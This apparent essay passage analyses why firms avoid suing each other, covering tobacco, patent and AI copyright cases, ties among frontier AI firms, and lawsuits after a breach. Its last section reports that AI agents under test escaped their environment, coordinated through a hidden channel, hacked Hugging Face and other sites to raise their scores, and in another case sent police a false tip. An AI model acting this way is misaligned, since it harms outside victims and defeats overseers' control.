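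Liggett, the weakest member of the joint defence, eventually left. It had about 2 per cent of the market, barely made an operating profit and carried heavy debts. Bennett LeBow controlled it through Brooke Group, of which he owned more than half. He gained little from the joint defence, and if leaving it went badly, his creditors would bear much of the loss. Dahiya and Yermack are surprised that the other companies didn't take the risk that he would leave more seriously, though Philip Morris had been paying part of Liggett's legal fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*.

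In March 1996, Liggett settled a class action by smokers and suits by five states seeking to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. It also promised to help the states' attorneys general against the other tobacco companies. At the time, LeBow was trying to take control of Reynolds's parent company, and the terms would have extended to Reynolds after a merger. Over two days, the other companies lost more than $7 billion in market value, while Brooke Group gained $30 million. Reynolds's shareholders rejected LeBow's plan a month later.

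Liggett's second settlement, with 22 states in March 1997, did more damage to the other companies. Liggett publicly acknowledged that smoking causes lung cancer and that nicotine is addictive. It agreed to hand over documents and, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Admission by Liggett*, promised testimony from current and former employees. In return, the states accepted $25 million immediately and up to 25 per cent of Liggett's pre-tax income for 25 years. PBS calculated that the yearly payment would have been zero based on Liggett's 1996 results.

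The joint defence still protected some of the documents. Gehan concluded that one member could not waive confidentiality for papers the companies' lawyers had shared unless all the others consented. Liggett therefore gave disputed papers to courts, where judges could decide whether the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud, which would end the protection. According to Orlando Weekly's *Biting the hand that feeds you*, several judges found that the papers indicated fraud.

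In June 1997, the large tobacco companies agreed to pay about $368.5 billion over 25 years in exchange for protection from class actions. The deal needed an act of Congress, but senators tried to raise the payments to $516 billion, and the companies abandoned it in April 1998. That November, they agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years without getting that protection. Liggett's earlier settlements would have let it sell cigarettes more cheaply than companies bound by the November agreement. To persuade LeBow to give up this advantage, Philip Morris paid Brooke Group $300 million for three minor cigarette brands that were worth far less.

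Liggett's departure was one of several causes. Damaging documents from another cigarette maker, Brown & Williamson, had leaked in 1994, the year Mississippi filed the first state suit. In August 1996, a Florida jury that had seen some of those documents awarded a smoker $750,000. States could also afford a long case, unlike the lawyers who had represented individual smokers. Still, the fall in share prices in March 1996 suggests investors thought Liggett's exit mattered.

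A truce over lawsuits can survive one company leaving, because the others may still prefer not to sue each other. The tobacco companies' defence was more fragile because each of them had similar evidence about what the whole industry knew. The plaintiffs needed only one cooperative company and could reward it out of what they expected to collect from the others. Philip Morris's $300 million was about 0.15 per cent of the states' settlement but enormous for Brooke Group. An industry with fewer companies has fewer possible defectors, but if they all hold the same secret, the company with least to gain from keeping it can expose them all.

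### Patent holdout

A repeat defendant can also use someone's property without permission and wait to see whether the owner sues. Heiden and Baron (2024), in *The Economic Impact of Patent Holdout*, call it "holdout" when a company knowingly uses a patent but avoids or delays paying for a licence the owner is willing to sell on reasonable terms. The opposite complaint, "holdup", is that patent owners demand too much from companies that have already built a product around the invention.

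Holdout is easiest when a claim is small. Heiden and Baron cite a survey in which the median cost of litigating a patent claim worth less than $1 million was $600,000, including an appeal. An owner suing over a $500,000 claim would therefore lose money even if certain to win, unless the court also awarded legal costs. Large users also have an advantage because they can afford to litigate in several countries for years. InterDigital, which licenses mobile-phone patents, gave Samsung a volume discount of 80 per cent. Its experts told an English court that without such discounts, it would have to sue large companies to get any royalties.

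Heiden and Baron estimate that holdout cost owners of essential mobile-phone patents between $7 billion and $28 billion in 2021. They start from court rulings that imply total royalties of 6 to 10 per cent of phone sales. They subtract 1 percentage point for cross-licensing and then the 2.8 to 3.45 per cent that phone makers paid. This leaves 1.55 to 6.2 per cent of sales, which were $455 billion that year.

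The estimate depends heavily on the starting percentage, and the gap would almost disappear if fair royalties totalled 4 per cent of sales. The percentages come from two 2017 court decisions, and an appeals court later set aside the American one because the judge had decided the royalties without a jury. Large buyers also get discounts in markets where nobody breaks the law. InterDigital, which earns most of its revenue from licences and would benefit from stronger remedies, funded the research.

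Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro argue that holdup is still a bigger danger than holdout and that courts should limit patent owners' remedies further. In the smartphone wars, a judge set Microsoft's royalties to Motorola at a tiny fraction of what Motorola had asked for, which offers some support for their view. Heiden and Baron concede that evidence on both problems is scarce. A 2023 study that Baron led for the European Commission did not find systemic problems in the licensing terms for essential patents. Holdout could therefore plausibly explain some low royalties, but its total cost is uncertain.

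### Copyright suits against AI developers

Developers trained their models on books and articles without asking the owners, many of whom had claims too small to justify a lawsuit. This only loosely resembles holdout, because developers argue they needed no licence and many authors had never offered one. American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances, and the main dispute is whether training qualifies.

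In 2024, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in a class action, which combines many people's claims in one suit. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that downloading millions of titles from pirate libraries was not. He then allowed the case over the pirated books to proceed as a class action. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

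The Anthropic settlement covered 482,460 works. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the copying was wilful, so a jury could have awarded from about $360 million to $72 billion. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), owners claimed more than 91 per cent of the works and can expect about $3,100 for each, often split between author and publisher. The judge cut the lawyers' requested fees from $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. Many authors got nothing because nobody had registered their copyright as the settlement required.

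The outcome fits Galanter's argument well. Anthropic paid to end the part of the case it had been losing. The ruling on training never reached an appeals court because only the authors had a reason to appeal it, and they gave up that chance when they settled. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* quotes an Anthropic lawyer saying that the fair-use ruling "remains the law today". That overstates its force, since other judges need not follow a trial judge's ruling, but developers can still cite it.

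The class action also made it much harder for the defendant to wait out the plaintiffs. An author with a $3,000 claim could never have paid for the case, but nearly half a million claims together attracted lawyers who could fund it. About 100 authors and publishers left the class and sued separately. The settlement does not end their claims, so one of those suits could still bring the question of training before an appeals court. Others have appealed parts of the settlement, mostly over legal fees, and a class member's appeal over payments and excluded books could delay the payouts.

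The main cases against other developers were still under way when the court approved Anthropic's settlement. The Next Web lists suits against Meta, Google and OpenAI, including publishers' claims against Meta and newspapers' claims against OpenAI. Meta had won an early ruling in June 2025, two days after Alsup's, when Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a claim by 13 authors because they offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, so a later plaintiff with better evidence could win.

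There is no publicly known agreement among the developers to share a defence or a judgment. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because a joint defence needs no written contract and defendants normally keep it confidential. Several developers belong to the same industry bodies, but that shows only that they have chances to talk. Each developer usually owes damages only for its own copying, so a cheap settlement with one does not increase what another owes. The developers therefore have less reason to share a judgment than the chicken producers did.

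A higher court's ruling on whether training is fair use would help or hurt all the developers, whichever company was the defendant. Each may prefer to let another take that risk. But Anthropic's separate settlement suggests that they are not following the tobacco companies' policy of never paying plaintiffs. The settlement's reported terms don't require Anthropic to help authors sue other developers, and Anthropic probably has few documents about how its competitors obtained their books. The settlement may affect those competitors mainly through its price of about $3,000 a book, which authors' lawyers can now quote to the next developer accused of downloading pirated copies.

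## Frontier AI companies: their ties and their lawsuits

Frontier firms rent computing capacity to each other, own shares in each other and resell each other's models. Outsiders used to learn about these ties mainly from press reports. But SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, sold shares to the public that June, and Anthropic did the same in November. Both had to tell investors which business partners they depended on.

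### Who owns, supplies and pays whom

Anthropic's ties are the best documented. It rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three sell its Claude models to their cloud customers alongside competing models. Anthropic warned in its final prospectus that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

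| Companies | Ownership | Trade between them | What a lawsuit could put at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic | Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033; Google resells Claude | Google's shares; Anthropic's future capacity and sales |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic | Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036; Amazon resells Claude | Amazon's shares; Anthropic's future capacity and sales |
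| SpaceX and Anthropic | None known | Anthropic rents capacity worth up to $120.5 billion until 2029 | Anthropic's capacity; a third of SpaceX's revenue |
| Google and SpaceX | Google bought shares in SpaceX in 2015 | Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for capacity | Google's capacity; SpaceX's rent |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 | OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services; Microsoft may use OpenAI's models until 2032 | Microsoft's shares and model access; OpenAI's capacity |
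| Amazon and OpenAI | Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion | OpenAI rents Amazon's computers | Amazon's investment; OpenAI's capacity and funding |
| Nvidia and its customers | Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Nvidia sells chips to most developers and to the cloud companies that serve them | Nvidia's investments; a customer's place in the queue for chips |

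An investor that sues a company it partly owns can lower the value of its own shares. Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $147 billion at the offering price. If a lawsuit by Google took 1 per cent off Anthropic's share price, Google would lose about $1.5 billion, so it would have no financial reason to bring a claim worth less than that. Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion from the same fall. It also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6 per cent, which would increase its loss.

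Neither investor can order Anthropic not to sue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". A company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Lichtenberg compares this to Microsoft's 1997 purchase of non-voting shares in Apple, a deal that also settled the two companies' patent disputes with a cross-licence.

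Anthropic's own exposure comes mostly from its need for computing capacity. It has committed to pay Google about $1.4 billion a month and Amazon about $0.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Long contracts bind the supplier too, so Google probably couldn't cut Anthropic off because of a lawsuit, but it could retaliate in less obvious ways. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports Anthropic's warning that its suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete.

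Suppliers also control a large part of Anthropic's sales. According to Lichtenberg, cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic lost customers because of a dispute, it might therefore lose funding as well.

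Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence. Its software can move work between several makes of chip, and it has agreed to lease data centres from other companies for $125.2 billion over five years. But Forlini lists Google and Amazon among the potential lenders for its infrastructure, at $20 billion and $15 billion, so Anthropic may owe them money even if it leases from others.

### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

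In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It soon took space in a second data centre. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the original price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By October, the companies had agreed to raise this to about $3.1 billion a month, starting in December. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, reports that Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did.

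Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other. This makes the lease easier to use for retaliation than Google's long contract, because the landlord could then cancel after a lawsuit without breaching the contract.

The threat is probably stronger against Anthropic than against SpaceX. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX in May whether it should publish the contracts. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" during a shortage. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, since it would otherwise have had to file the contracts. But if it was right, the same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to find another supplier.

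Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what it could lose. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2 of revenue for each dollar of computing. At that ratio, if it went three months without capacity that it rents for $3.1 billion a month, it would lose about $19 billion in revenue and save about $9 billion in rent, for a net loss of about $10 billion. Even a one in ten chance of this would outweigh a claim against SpaceX worth less than $1 billion. The estimate is probably too high, because some of the capacity serves research instead of customers and Anthropic would have 90 days to look for a replacement.

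### Nvidia and the ties that nobody publishes

Nvidia sells chips to companies that sue each other and also owns shares in them. In November 2026, Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion to a private sale of Anthropic shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A shareholder with equal stakes in two litigants gains nothing when one pays damages to the other, and it bears part of the legal fees. Nvidia would therefore have reason to prefer that its customers not sue each other. But its $10 billion bought less than 1 per cent of Anthropic and no votes. Its control over scarce chips would give it more influence than its shares do, and there is no public evidence that it has used its chips or its shares to discourage a lawsuit.

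Some ties are much harder to see than these. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google and Amazon report their deals to supply Anthropic only as part of larger totals in their accounts. Any terms in these deals that limit lawsuits are even harder to find.

### The lawsuits so far

Every publicly known lawsuit between American frontier firms comes from Musk or his companies.

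| Dispute | Ties between the two sides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk against OpenAI, over its change from a charity to a business | Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it money | OpenAI countersued in 2025; a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 |
| xAI against OpenAI, over trade secrets | No significant trade known | Dismissed in June 2026 |
| X and xAI against Apple, over antitrust | Apple's App Store distributes their apps | Settled in September 2026 on secret terms |
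| X and xAI against OpenAI, in the same antitrust suit | No significant trade known | Still under way in mid-September 2026 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, over OpenAI's deal with Amazon | Microsoft is OpenAI's shareholder, supplier and licensee | New contract in April 2026; no lawsuit |

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded, which was to develop AI safely for the public's benefit. No other suit between frontier firms has come as close to addressing safety. Musk sued partly as a former donor, so a rival that had never given OpenAI money could not have made the same argument.

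The case was useful to the public despite the jury's verdict. In January 2026, the court released thousands of pages of evidence, including diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Regulators would have struggled to get most of this without their own investigation.

In the trade-secrets case, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to learn how the company built its Grok models. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI itself. She let xAI try again, but the case had ended by June, barring an appeal by xAI. xAI had also sued one of the engineers directly. Suing a departing employee is less risky than suing a rival because the employee can't retaliate on the same scale, though he also can't pay as much in damages.

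### Apple's settlement with Musk's companies

xAI and Musk's social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. Apple had built OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone, and the plaintiffs argued that this was a conspiracy to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. On 14 September 2026, they asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple permanently. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reports that Judge Mark Pittman agreed the same day and left the claims against OpenAI in place.

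OpenAI asked to see the settlement between SpaceXAI and Apple, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims. Judge Pittman first ordered the two companies to show him the terms privately, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. He then refused OpenAI's request because the settlement was not relevant to the case against it, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports. In 2012, Samsung did obtain the terms of Apple's licence to HTC, because they bore directly on whether Apple deserved a sales ban.

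OpenAI had a second reason to be curious. As in the price-fixing example, a defendant that stays in the case can owe everything the others haven't paid. If the plaintiffs proved a loss of $1 billion and Apple had settled for $100 million, OpenAI would owe $2.9 billion. Apple's departure could therefore have increased what OpenAI would owe if it lost, without OpenAI knowing how much Apple had paid. A judgment-sharing agreement between the two would limit OpenAI's exposure, but nobody has reported one.

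Musk's companies settled with Apple but kept suing OpenAI. X and Grok reach iPhone users through Apple's App Store, so Apple could hurt them far more than OpenAI could. The truce model predicts this choice. But Apple may have offered a good settlement, or the evidence against it may have been weaker. The terms are secret, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

### Microsoft's dispute with OpenAI

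A dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI never reached a court. Their contract gave Microsoft special rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a large partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing, and Microsoft reportedly considered suing. In April, the two companies rewrote their contract to let OpenAI offer its products on other clouds, which removed the grounds for a possible suit.

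Microsoft had more to lose from suing OpenAI than almost any other plaintiff would have. It owned about a quarter of OpenAI, sold it computing capacity and used its models in its own products. OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers and its consent to the Amazon deal. The outcome was probably good for customers, who gained a choice of cloud providers, whereas a Microsoft victory would have kept them on Microsoft's cloud. Because no court ruled, other developers and their cloud suppliers still don't know how far exclusive rights like Microsoft's extend.

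### How well the truce model fits

The record so far seems to fit the model's prediction, though there are few data points. Firms that trade heavily with each other settle disputes privately, and the lawsuits come from a plaintiff with little commercial exposure to the defendant. The five American frontier firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX) form ten pairs. At least five of these pairs have large commercial ties, because Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and buys it from SpaceX, which also supplies Anthropic. Only one pair, SpaceX and OpenAI, has gone to court, and a pair chosen at random would have had up to a one in two chance of having no known large tie. The three lawsuits are not independent tests either, since one person controls the plaintiffs.

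Personal enmity explains the record at least as well. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have publicly attacked each other for years. In the standard example, the truce covers claims worth up to 90, but a plaintiff with a claim worth only 10 will still sue if it would pay more than 80 to see the defendant suffer. Enmity therefore produces weak suits as well as strong ones, which may be why a jury rejected one of Musk's cases and a judge dismissed another. Legal enforcement can't rely on enmity, because grudges don't depend on how much the defendant has harmed the public.

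Weak claims could also explain why the other firms don't sue. Perhaps they seldom break the law in ways that harm each other. The Microsoft dispute is one of the few cases in which outsiders know of a possible claim.

No American frontier firm appears to have sued another over patents or the safety of its models. The firms hold patents on methods that competitors probably use, so the absence of patent suits is the closer parallel to the chip makers. OpenAI promised in October 2024 to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't threaten it, sue it or help someone else to do so. This is an open statement of the strategy from the repeated game, though a promise that one company makes to everyone is easier to withdraw than a cross-licence. Rivals may have no safety claim to bring, because they can't enforce the state AI safety acts and few other laws would give them damages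 for a danger that hasn't yet hurt them.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, which can breach the stronger model's terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic does not appear to have sued any of the companies behind the fake accounts, although it doesn't depend on them for computing power or money. Independence from an offender is therefore not enough to produce a lawsuit. These companies are hard to identify to a judge's satisfaction, and an American judgment is hard to collect in China. A plaintiff would also have to show in discovery how it detected the accounts, which would help future offenders avoid detection.

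American developers have another reason to be careful about what they ask a court to decide. They defend their own training on books and articles as fair use. A suit over distillation could rely on the contract alone and avoid copyright. But a plaintiff that also claimed to own its model's output might win a ruling that authors could cite against it. This is the cost *k* in the truce model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

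Some of the companies have responded to distillation by helping each other detect it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the members agreed to share information about threats to their models, weaknesses in them and worrying new capabilities. News emerged in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to exchange information on distillation.

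The exchange is useful because a developer that one company blocks can take the same questions to another. Each company sees only its own customers, and a few hundred accounts sending similar questions may look harmless. If one company describes the pattern it found, such as the wording of the questions or the way the accounts paid, the others can search for it. Shared detection may protect the companies better than a lawsuit, which would take years, but it produces no public evidence and no ruling on whether distillation is illegal.

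Musk's company was not a member of the Forum when it sued OpenAI. The Forum's members, which cooperate on safety, have not sued each other. Musk himself was already suing OpenAI, which could explain both why his company sued and why it had not joined.

### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Safety cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually judge exchanges of information by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Telling a rival which accounts are attacking its model has little effect on prices or output. Sharing release dates for upcoming models is legally riskier, and agreeing to delay a dangerous model is riskier still because it limits what customers can buy.

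Courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is unsafe. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed with each other not to release untested models would need a better justification, such as that customers won't buy models they can't trust.

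People who want more cooperation argue that this uncertainty discourages even harmless exchanges. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less guidance. Congress has dealt with similar problems before. A 2015 law exempted companies from antitrust liability for sharing information on cyber threats, and since the 1980s companies that register a joint research project have faced ordinary rather than triple damages. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan.

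The case against a broad antitrust exemption starts with the carmakers' agreement on pollution equipment, which they also presented as cooperation for the public good. Antitrust is one of the few laws that customers can enforce against a frontier firm when its rivals won't. An exemption covering release dates or prices would remove the customers' claim where rivals are least likely to sue each other. Lina Khan, who opened a federal inquiry into the cloud companies' investments in AI developers when she chaired the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg. An exemption limited to attack patterns and model weaknesses would avoid most of this problem.

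Even lawful cooperation can make lawsuits less likely. Suppose that warnings from other Forum members are worth 20 to a company in every period, and that it would lose them if it sued a member. In the truce model, this raises the threshold for suing from 90 to 108 (0.9 × 120), so the company no longer files a claim worth 95. Members also need to know that rivals won't use their reports against them in court, or they will report less. A promise not to do so works like a covenant not to sue over the dangers that members consider serious enough to report. The Forum has not published its agreement, so outsiders can't check whether it includes such a promise.

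The opposite effect is also possible, because a company that shares information may learn about violations it would never have found alone. The study of 3GPP found that working together did not stop phone makers from suing each other. Their phones had to work on the same networks whatever happened in court, so neither side could easily expel the other. A member of the Frontier Model Forum lacks this protection. If the others stopped sending it warnings, its models would work just as well, but it would have to discover new attacks by itself.

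## The Hugging Face breach: the injured company did not sue

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, but Hugging Face asked for records and computing power instead of suing. A nonprofit and the state of California, neither of which was the target of the break-in, later took OpenAI to court.

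### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, in an environment that should have kept them off the public internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer dangerous requests than usual, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the lawsuit described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The agents were looking for data that would raise their test scores.

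Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. In August, OpenAI reported that it had seen models leaving the test environment in late May and had let the test continue (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

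The agents had other victims besides Hugging Face. In May and June, they uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. Agents made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a German website. Modal Labs, which rents out computing capacity, was also affected. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites as victims, and reports that OpenAI warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

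Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had entered the systems of three organisations.

### What Hugging Face asked for

In late July, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly demanded that OpenAI release the agents' traces, the full records of what they did, so that researchers everywhere could study them. He also demanded computing power worth $100 million to help Hugging Face's users build defences against such attacks.

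OpenAI had not agreed to either demand when The Next Web reported them, and there is no public sign that it has since. It did publish a technical report and independent reports, which partly met the first demand, but OpenAI chose what went into its own report. Full traces would let other researchers look for things that OpenAI missed or left out, but they would also give competitors a detailed picture of how its models behave with their safeguards lowered. Paying $100 million would have set a precedent for how much to pay after similar accidents, which could easily happen.

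A day after Delangue's demands, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that defenders need AI models they can run themselves. Hugging Face was a founding member and OpenAI did not join. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

### Why it may have stayed out of court

Hugging Face doesn't seem to depend on OpenAI for anything important, so the truce model's explanation, that it had too much to lose from a fight, seems weak. When commercial AI tools blocked its attempts to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, it switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. It also publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million, an unlikely step for a company trying to stay on good terms with it.

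Hugging Face's indirect ties to OpenAI are stronger. Amazon and Nvidia both invested in Hugging Face in 2023 and have since backed OpenAI. Neither is known to have asked Hugging Face not to sue. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, the decision whether to sue will belong to a company that sells chips to OpenAI and owns shares in it. Elpida's bankruptcy could have released its patents from a truce. This sale could do the opposite by moving a claim from a company with little exposure to one with a lot. If Nvidia and Hugging Face were already discussing a sale in July, Hugging Face may also have wanted to avoid a lawsuit that would make the company harder to value.

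Hugging Face might also have feared the precedent. It publishes software for building agents, so a ruling that developers are liable for everything their agents do could later be used against it. A narrower ruling on careless testing would pose little risk to it, because it is not known to run hacking tests on anything like OpenAI's scale. Anthropic would have had more reason to fear a precedent if OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, because it would have been asking a court to condemn something its own agents had done.

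Hugging Face's provable losses may have been small. American law on computer break-ins mostly compensates victims for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and Hugging Face contained the attack within days. If these costs came to $4 million, a lawsuit cost $3 million, and Hugging Face had a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would lose $0.6 million on average by suing. California's computer-access law lets a judge make the loser pay the winner's lawyers, which would turn this into an average gain of $1.2 million. That is a small return for years of litigation, and about 1 per cent of what Delangue asked for.

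A lawsuit would also have let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security. OpenAI could have argued that weak protection was partly to blame, and customers whose data the agents reached could have used the evidence in their own claims. But Hugging Face does not seem to have tried to hide the breach, since many of the published numbers come from its own reconstruction of the attack.

Delangue said he chose not to sue because the whole field should learn from the attack. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), he treats the breach as a problem for the industry, not the failure of one company. This view suits his business, which depends on people sharing models openly, but it could still be sincere. Discovery would probably have been the surest way for Hugging Face to get the traces, but judges often order the parties to keep such material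 confidential, so the company might not have been able to share them.

Delangue's account of the breach would also have made a poor legal argument. He called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while some security researchers blamed human error because OpenAI had apparently failed to isolate its test environment. If the attack was something new, the case for an industry-wide fund is stronger, but OpenAI can more easily argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. A mistake by an engineer would weaken the case for a fund but make a lawsuit easier to win.

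The best evidence against forbearance as the main explanation is that the other victims apparently didn't sue either. CNBC reported at the end of September that a nonprofit's lawsuit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, so apparently none of the dozens of organisations that the agents had entered had sued by then. In the earlier example, each claim holder had a one in ten chance of being an outsider, so the chance of finding no outsider among 24 claim holders is only about 8 per cent. The operator of a small German website also has far less to fear from OpenAI than a rival developer does. Most of the victims probably had claims that weren't worth the cost of a lawsuit.

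Some may also have settled privately. Hugging Face still has until July 2028 to bring a federal claim over the break-in, and a year longer under California's computer-access law.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST could not sue directly under California's computer-access law, because only the owner or lessee of a computer can do so. It instead relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a business's violation of almost any other law as unfair competition.

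A 2004 ballot measure requires private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law to have lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, as long as the spending served a mission the organisation already had and was not preparation for a lawsuit. OpenAI can still dispute whether the breach forced LASST to spend anything.

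A private plaintiff can't collect damages under this law, and LASST hasn't asked for any. It wants an injunction. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the proposed injunction would require OpenAI to stop "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and to stop unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios he hoped this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

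If OpenAI broke the injunction, LASST could ask the same judge for sanctions without starting a new case or proving a new loss. But the first term mostly repeats what the law already requires, and the main dispute is likely to be over the word "knowingly". OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face reported it, so a similar attack might not break the injunction. An order requiring specific precautions, such as a test network with no route to the internet, would be easier to enforce.

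LASST also cited a letter, signed by OpenAI and other technology companies, that urged organisations to treat cyber defence as an urgent priority. LASST argued that OpenAI was leaving everyone else to bear the risks that its own decisions created. The truce model leaves out this effect, which economists would call an externality.

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same law, with Whitmer among their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face breach, then lists incidents at more than one developer, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A plaintiff that expected to need any of the five as a supplier or investor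 would be unlikely to sue them all at once.

### California's lawsuit

Several states pressured OpenAI before any of them sued over the breach. A coalition of attorneys general demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress from both parties proposed a law that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued on 16 November.

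California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one incident that Bonta describes, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

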